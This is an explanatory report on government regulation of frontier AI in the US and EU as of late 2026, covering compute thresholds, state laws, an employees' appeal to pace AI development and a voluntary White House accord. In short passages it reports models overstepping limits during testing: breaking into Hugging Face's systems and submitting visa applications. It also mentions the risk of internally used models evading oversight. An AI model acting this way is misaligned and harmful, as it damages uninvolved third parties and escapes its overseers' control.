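# Government regulation of advanced AI in the United States and the European Union: the case for it, the rules in force and the causes of delay

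## What it means to regulate advanced AI, and who can do it

Regulation of advanced AI is the set of public rules on how companies build, test, protect and release the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Researchers and legislators call these frontier models, and each law defines them differently. As of early December 2026, the European Union has binding rules for frontier models. The United States has them only at state level, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2 December 2026).

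Many researchers, companies and legislators argue that governments, rather than researchers or firms, should set the safety requirements for these models. How well governments can do this depends a good deal on who has the power to pass a rule, how long that takes, and whether a court could tell which models the rule covers.

### From training run to release

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. This takes thousands of chips and often months. The developer then trains the model further on selected examples and on tasks with a reward for success, so that it follows instructions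 and works through problems. Staff and outside evaluators test it, for instance by asking it for help with weapons or having it attack practice computer systems. Finally, the developer releases the model through an app, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

Much can go wrong before that last step. The weights are files that a thief can copy whether or not the product is on sale. Testers have to give a model tools, and sometimes a network connection, to find out what it can do with them, so a flaw in the test environment may let it reach real systems. Developers also use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to customers.

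A rule that applies only from the point of sale misses all of this. California's frontier AI law therefore requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights and how they manage the risk that a model used internally evades oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). EU law is less clear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. But the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and go into many products, and excludes any model used only for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. The two texts therefore point to different answers on whether the Act covers a model that does harm during a test.

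### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

The weakest rule is a researcher's own norm, such as declining to publish a dangerous method. It binds one person, and an employer can usually find someone else to do the work. Company policy applies more widely, mainly through the safety framework, a developer's published plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. But the executives who approve a framework can also rewrite it. A voluntary commitment is a promise the company makes in public, often alongside its rivals or at a government's request. Breaking it may do some damage to the company's reputation, but no court or agency can enforce the promise as such. California's legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They gave this as a reason for making the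 reports mandatory.

Technical standards supply the detail that promises leave out, such as how to run a particular test or secure a server. They are usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. In the United States, a likely author of such standards is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have established such a centre in law to develop voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The EU pairs voluntary codes with binding duties. More than 180 organisations have signed its code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. Signing gives a company a documented way to show that it complies with the legal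 duties, which apply whether or not it signs.

An executive order is a US president's written instruction to federal agencies. It is fast because it needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on powers the president already holds. The next president can also cancel it, as President Biden's successor did with his order on AI. That order used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and California's legislature later chose the same figure, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

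A statute with penalties lasts until legislators change it or a court strikes it down, and it gives a public authority the power to punish violations. Under a licence, the developer must get permission before it acts, as a drug company must before it sells a new medicine. No law on frontier AI in force in the EU or the US states requires a licence. A developer whose model will cross the EU's main threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will, but does not have to wait for approval.

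The strictest form of regulation is a ban. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. These bans cover particular uses. Neither the EU nor any of the US states with frontier AI laws bans a model for being too capable.

Stronger kinds of rule often depend on weaker ones. California's statute requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which makes the company's own policy legally binding. The statute lists the topics the framework must cover, but the company chooses its own risk thresholds, so a company that promises less has fewer legal duties under its framework.

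### How Congress and the EU make law

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes the usual path of a federal bill. A member of the House or Senate introduces the bill, and it goes to a committee that covers its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, and the chair chooses which ones get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members vote on amendments. If a majority of the committee approves the bill, the full chamber can vote on it. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether that vote happens, and a simple majority can then pass the bill fairly quickly.

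The Senate is slower because a simple majority cannot end debate on an ordinary bill, so opponents can delay it by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, even though passing the bill takes only a majority. Both chambers must then agree on identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which it rarely gets. A bill that has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

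A frontier AI statute will need some Republican votes in Congress. Democrats won the November 2026 elections with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, they will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a Senate debate, and further from the number needed to override a veto by President Trump.

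In the EU, the Commission, the Union's executive body, drafts a proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each amend it and then negotiate until both can adopt the same text. The Council normally decides by a weighted majority, so one government cannot block a law, and no president can veto it. If the law is a regulation, it applies directly in all 27 countries.

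The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the schedule. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, though the Commission could fine the developers of those models only from August 2026. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. Phasing gives companies time to prepare, but it also gives legislators time to change rules before they apply.

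### Preemption, floors and ceilings

American states can pass their own AI laws, but federal law can displace them under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer an intent to override state law from the federal law's structure and purpose.

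How much authority states lose to federal preemption depends on whether the federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a national minimum that leaves states free to require more. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and allows stricter ones. A ceiling prohibits states from going further than the federal standard. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. A state could still require reports within 72 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling. A federal law can sometimes set a ceiling without saying so explicitly. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes Supreme Court decisions that found a state law preempted because it conflicted with Congress's goal of setting a ceiling.

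A few words in a federal AI law can therefore determine whether it adds to state laws or replaces them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier models, first wrote a clause barring new state obligations in three areas and are now rewriting it as a minimum standard that states may exceed.

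### How a law identifies the models it covers

Most frontier laws rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. In its guidelines, the European Commission says this is practical because computation combines a model's size and the quantity of its training data in a single number. It adds that developers can estimate that number before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission concedes that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

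For many large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from how training works. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each weight should change takes about four more. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

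C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well under half the 10^26 threshold in US state law. Under the AI Act, a model above the EU threshold counts as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, unless its developer shows otherwise. A model of this size could therefore be subject to the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models and still fall outside California's frontier law.

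The formula covers a single run, so the rules must define what else counts toward the total. California adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission also counts the computation used for privately generated training data, even data the developer discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. The Commission excludes safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A distilled model can therefore be considerably more capable than its official count suggests.

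A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation, and as budgets grow, models well behind the frontier also exceed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the EU's threshold outdated in April and reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission can adjust it without a new law, through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers in the regulation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

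Revenue is a simpler test. California imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This spares small companies those duties, but revenue does not measure danger, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future.

Lawmakers have had less success with thresholds based on training cost. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", according to a California Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. New York's legislature first used a similar pair of tests, then dropped the cost test to match California, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations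 (RAISE Act)*.

Tested ability comes closest to what worries legislators, and it is the formal test in the AI Act. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time, so the Act does not have to define a fixed level of ability. Computation above a threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may try to rebut, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

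### Why "near-AGI" is hard to write into law

Some of the strongest arguments for regulation concern near-AGI (artificial general intelligence) systems, meaning models close to human level across most intellectual work. No law in force uses this category. A court would struggle to apply "human level" until someone specified which humans, which tasks and what score. The choice of tasks matters because a model can pass an expert's examination in one subject and fail at something routine in another. The European Commission faced a milder version of this problem when it had to define a general-purpose model. It concluded that a precise list of capabilities was "not feasible" and chose, as a rough guide, 10^23 operations plus the ability to generate language, images or video.

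Another difficulty is that developers learn what a model can do by testing it, largely after training, while duties such as guarding the weights need to start earlier. Test results also depend on the tools the testers supply and how hard they try, and much of the testing takes place inside the company. Under California's law, the officials who review its definitions must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computation meets the first two criteria well and the third passably. Every currently available wording of "near-AGI" does badly on all three, which is probably why legislators keep using numerical thresholds they know are crude.

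### Who has binding frontier rules in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois are the three states that have enacted frontier AI laws, all on a common template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but only California's is in force. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the governor of Illinois signed that state's law in July, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

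| Jurisdiction | Law | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
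| United States (federal) | None | Bills pending in Congress |

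## The 2026 appeal by AI company employees, and the argument for government rules

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much that would speed up progress, but the signatories see a real risk that AI's capabilities will advance faster than people can understand or control them. Governments, companies and the public might then need extra time to improve security and oversight. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would pull ahead, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on such tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

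The request is narrow. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they proposed no law, agency, licence or penalty. They left open what should trigger a slowdown and who would decide. The headline of Gold's CNN report on the statement, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, goes well beyond the statement's text. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

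The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first evening, lists 1,134 people: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller firms. The total soon reached 1,171 and was 1,324 on 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Most employees did not sign; an estimate based on LinkedIn staff numbers, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the share who did at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

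### Disagreements among the signatories

Seventy signatories had added public comments by the first evening, and the comments show little agreement beyond the text of the appeal. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and thought a careless one could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a researched plan to one improvised in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take or whether automated research was the right target, and he hoped the result would not be excessive.

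John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement mainly because it let people at rival companies see that others shared their concern. He wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved, but Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation now. The 1,300 signatures therefore can't all be counted as support for a frontier AI law.

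The companies' replies were friendly but vague. OpenAI said that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world needs to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic supported the petition and pointed to its own June research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment to CNN. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reported that on the day the name of Meta's chief scientist appeared on the list of signatories, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories talked of little but "doom".

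OpenAI's position soon became firmer. In September its head of global affairs wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Earlier calls, 2023 and 2024

Requests of this kind had a poor record. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. The letter said governments should impose the pause if the laboratories would not. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company that July. *Coordinated Pausing* points out that such calls were weakened by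 having no link to tests for dangerous capabilities. It also cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. At least among experts, a pause that depends on test results had much more support than the letter's failure would suggest.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to take the licence away. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for a licensing law that September, but Congress never passed one. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

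*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) made a less dramatic proposal and had more success. It called for governments to set safety standards for frontier models, make developers register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on the largest training runs, and the state laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It is hard to know whether the paper caused any of this, but legislators have mostly adopted the reporting duties and left out the licences.

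In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio and colleagues asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to set up expert oversight bodies and adopt rules that would tighten automatically as models reached certain levels of ability. The day after publication, an AI summit opened in Seoul, where 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, who helped write the paper, signed *Pacing the Frontier* two years later as vice-presidents at Meta and Google.

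### Harm to people outside the companies

The case for binding rules goes further than the statement does, and starts from the fact that a developer's mistakes can hurt people who never dealt with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, during an internal test in which Hugging Face had no part. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) warned that models which researchers cannot reliably control endanger digital infrastructure and essential services. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such harm, as a factory spends too little on preventing pollution.

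*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises a good objection. Many of the worst risks of advanced AI may fall first on the developers and their immediate users, so companies have a selfish reason to be careful. But that reason may not be strong enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing firms, assumes that a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Even so, both firms always race under some conditions, and they would race in fewer cases if they counted society's losses as well as their own.

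Liability law might make companies count those losses without a new regulator, because the threat of being sued gives them a reason to take precautions. This may work well enough for a break-in at a single firm, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $2 billion. It would therefore turn down a $5 billion safety measure that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the cover insurers were willing to sell. Victims would also have to prove which model harmed them, often with records that only the developer holds.

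### Why a careful company loses ground

The signatories' main argument is about competition, and a small example shows how it works. Two firms each have a new model and must choose between testing it thoroughly and racing to release it. Their profits, in arbitrary units, depend on both choices:

| | Firm B tests | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
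| Firm A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by testing. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by testing. Racing earns A one unit more whatever B does, so game theorists call it the dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both firms race and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' situation in those terms.

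Now suppose the government fines firms that race. Let p be the expected penalty, which is the chance that the regulator catches a firm multiplied by the fine. Racing now earns 4 − p against a firm that tests and 2 − p against a firm that races. Testing is the better choice in both cases if

4 − p < 3 and 2 − p < 1, which both mean p > 1.

With an expected penalty above 1, both firms test, both earn 3 and neither pays a fine. They are better off than without the rule, so a company can have a selfish reason to ask for regulation. With an expected penalty of 0.5, both firms still race and keep 1.5 each, so the rule costs them money and makes nobody safer.

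The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause if safety work fell too far behind, partly because of competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

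Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July statement by saying, "They could just stop." He is partly right. Albergotti (2026) noted in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that OpenAI slowed its frontier work in August 2026 because of safety concerns, so a company can slow down alone, at least after a serious accident. Anthropic accepts in *When AI builds itself* that one laboratory could pause immediately, but argues that this would mostly change which company was ahead. A company with a lead can also use it to do safety work, but the lead may be short. Competition therefore explains why no company will stop for a year much better than it excuses a company that skips a few weeks of testing.

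### What the two-firm example leaves out

The result depends on the numbers in the table. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher who signed the statement, argues that a race towards very dangerous AI may be less hopeless than a prisoner's dilemma. He imagines two countries, with a 50% chance of human extinction if one rushes ahead alone and a 10% chance if neither does. A country that expects its rival to hold back may then decide that winning is not worth the extra 40 percentage points of risk. The equivalent change in the table would be to cut the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Each firm would then test or race according to what it expected the other to do, so the firms would need reliable information about each other more than they would need fines.

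For a regulator, the game can also be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because both players may do better by being reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn more in each round than two careful ones. Over the whole game, careful players can expect 59 points each, and reckless players 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Recklessness therefore leaves both worse off only if the risk of ruin is above 9/68, or about 13%. Companies that believed the risk was 5% would expect to gain from recklessness and would probably oppose a rule, even though a 5% risk might be unacceptable to everyone else.

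The example also leaves out foreign rivals. If firm B is abroad and the penalty applies only to firm A, A tests and earns 1, while B races and earns 4. When the statement appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" A national law can still end the race between companies in the same country, and Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about an international agreement. But he concedes that competition from abroad weakens the case for restraint at home. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) propose an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, which would need the agreement of governments that do not trust each other.

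The required fine also depends on how likely the regulator is to catch firms that race. It has to be above 2 if the regulator would catch half of them, and above 10 if it would catch one in ten. A fine of 10 is two and a half times the largest profit in the table. Catching these firms may be hard because, as Anthropic observes, training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. SiliconANGLE (2026) similarly says of enforcing an international agreement that inspectors can walk around a nuclear enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre.

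The example also assumes that the law punishes the right thing. Suppose a clumsy rule added paperwork costing 1.5 units to every test, with fines high enough to make both firms comply. They would earn 1.5 each, less than when they were racing, and the paperwork might not make the models any safer. Song, who supports building the tools for a slowdown, warned in her comment against arbitrary thresholds that miss the real risk and hold back innovation. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, where few outsiders could examine them.

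### Whether researchers can refuse

If a company has trouble slowing down alone, a single employee has even less influence, because the company can replace anyone who refuses to do the work. According to openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of Parliament that the companies themselves think, "If we don't do it, somebody else will."

But scientists have sometimes held back collectively. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. They also advised against some experiments for the time being. *The history, epistemology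 and strategy* finds a surprisingly varied record of technologies that people delayed or gave up, including some that had once looked inevitable.

Asilomar is the best counterexample to the claim that researchers cannot regulate themselves, but it depended on conditions that frontier AI lacks. Most of the biologists worked at universities and relied on a small number of public funders. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow, so within about two years a government agency was backing the scientists' norm. Frontier AI researchers mostly work for companies with private investors, and no public body can stop their funding. A joint refusal by several chief scientists would still be powerful, but they would have to trust one another not to give in, and their companies already have the same problem.

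### What a government can do that a company cannot

A government can make every developer in its territory follow the same rule, including those that would never volunteer, and can demand information that developers would rather keep private. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules. They also decide what to reveal. OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use AI in their work and thinks such publication should eventually be mandatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Jason Wolfe, a signatory from OpenAI, wanted to start with this kind of disclosure about training, internal use and released products, because voters and legislators cannot make decisions without it.

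Even Schulman's voluntary approach might need government help. Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination. Unless the government gives them permission, competitors who agree to delay their products risk breaking laws against collusion, even if their motives are good.

Officials know much less about frontier models than the people who build them. This is a strong argument against writing detailed technical instructions into a statute, but a weak one against reporting duties, which exist to give officials the missing information. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI, the federal office that already tests models by agreement. Carlsmith would go further and make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certified that a system met clear safety standards. He compares this to the detailed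 safety cases that governments require for nuclear power and commercial flight. For either proposal, the government would need skilled staff and would have to compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

Critics also suspect that the large companies want rules in order to keep out smaller rivals. Altman gave them some evidence when he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed, although he said he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Lehane's answer is to apply the requirements only to the few well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems. California similarly limits its heavier duties to companies above a revenue threshold. These limits protect startups, but they do not stop the largest companies from steering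 technical standards towards methods they already use. The suspicion is reasonable, and checking it requires reading each bill and working out who would bear the costs.

### Whether the public has agreed to the risk

The last part of the argument concerns who has the right to decide. Democratic theorists hold that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that no single company should shape the technology's future. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed the statement described how far the public is from giving informed consent. The employee wrote that many politicians still suspect the reported abilities are marketing, while people inside the companies debate whether AI will advance itself beyond their control in two years or in four.

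Using a chatbot is hardly the same as accepting the risks of a training run, which also fall on people who have never used one. This weakens the objection that people accept AI by using it, as they accepted cars and the internet without formally consenting. A stronger objection is that elected politicians have already had a say, since Congress has considered frontier AI bills and passed none, and voters can replace its members. This would be a fair answer if Congress had openly debated the risk and decided to accept it, but a bill that dies in committee usually involves no such decision. The consent argument is therefore a good reason for legislatures to vote on the question, but it does not establish how strict the rules should be. A vote in Congress would also give no say to people at risk in other countries.

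## The White House accord of September 2026 and company self-regulation

On 29 September 2026, two months after the employees' appeal, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary one-page agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

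Meta's Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea for the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg talked to Johnson at a state dinner for China's president about a week before the signing, then sent a draft to other executives. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered support, and administration officials helped to shape the text. The accord was public, unlike the rules for frontier models that the companies had discussed with officials at the White House in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government would not publish those rules.

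### The four layers

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and should stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

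The accord's controls apply during training as well as after release, so they clearly cover a model that causes harm during a test. EU law may not cover that case.

Large American companies already control their accounts in much the same way, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee. But under a 2002 federal law, the board committee must choose the auditor, the auditor must follow standards set by a public oversight board, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. The accord has no penalties, no standard for the audits and no rule on who picks the auditor. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the accord would not oblige the company to tell the public or delay the model.

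The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. Elon Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework" and thought it better than companies grading only their own. But the accord doesn't provide for companies to inspect each other. At the meetings they would write the standards for their own work, which is probably a weaker check than inspection.

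One sentence looks ahead to legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." It commits nobody to supporting a bill, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

### Who signed

The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), Zuckerberg and Huang. A later Associated Press story names Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory, almost certainly by mistake. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the agency's report from that day, lists Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman spent part of the day giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

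Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, so their failure to sign this accord is a step back. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the government no way to make them join.

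### What has happened to the promised oversight

Trump said on the day that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but he named no members and did not explain how it would work. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force seems to have taken the committee's place. Its leaders are all senior officials in Trump's government and report to him and his chief of staff, so it is hardly independent. Nothing the White House had released by 4 October gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

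The task force has been busier than this beginning suggested. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces its first "action" to an incident in which, according to the State Department, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. On 15 October the task force adopted a charter, which began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models.

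On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, the force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should have formed an internal team to monitor safety, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review its compliance.

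These dates make the accord easier to check, because by January outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company still writes its own minimum standards. There are also still no penalties and no common audit standard.

### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord is the third large set of promises of this kind in just over three years. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight commitments to President Biden's White House, including promises to let outsiders test their models before release, to protect unreleased weights and to publish what their models could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks.

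| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Central promise | Testing before release, security, public reporting | A published framework with limits on severe risk | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at signing; first dates set in December |
| Promise to stop if the risk is too high | No | Yes, in extreme cases | No |
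| Penalty | None | None | None |

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues examined the first of these in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

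A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because Wang and her colleagues could score only what was public, and companies have a fair reason to keep their security arrangements private. But the promise was meant to reassure outsiders, who had no way of telling whether most of the signatories had kept it.

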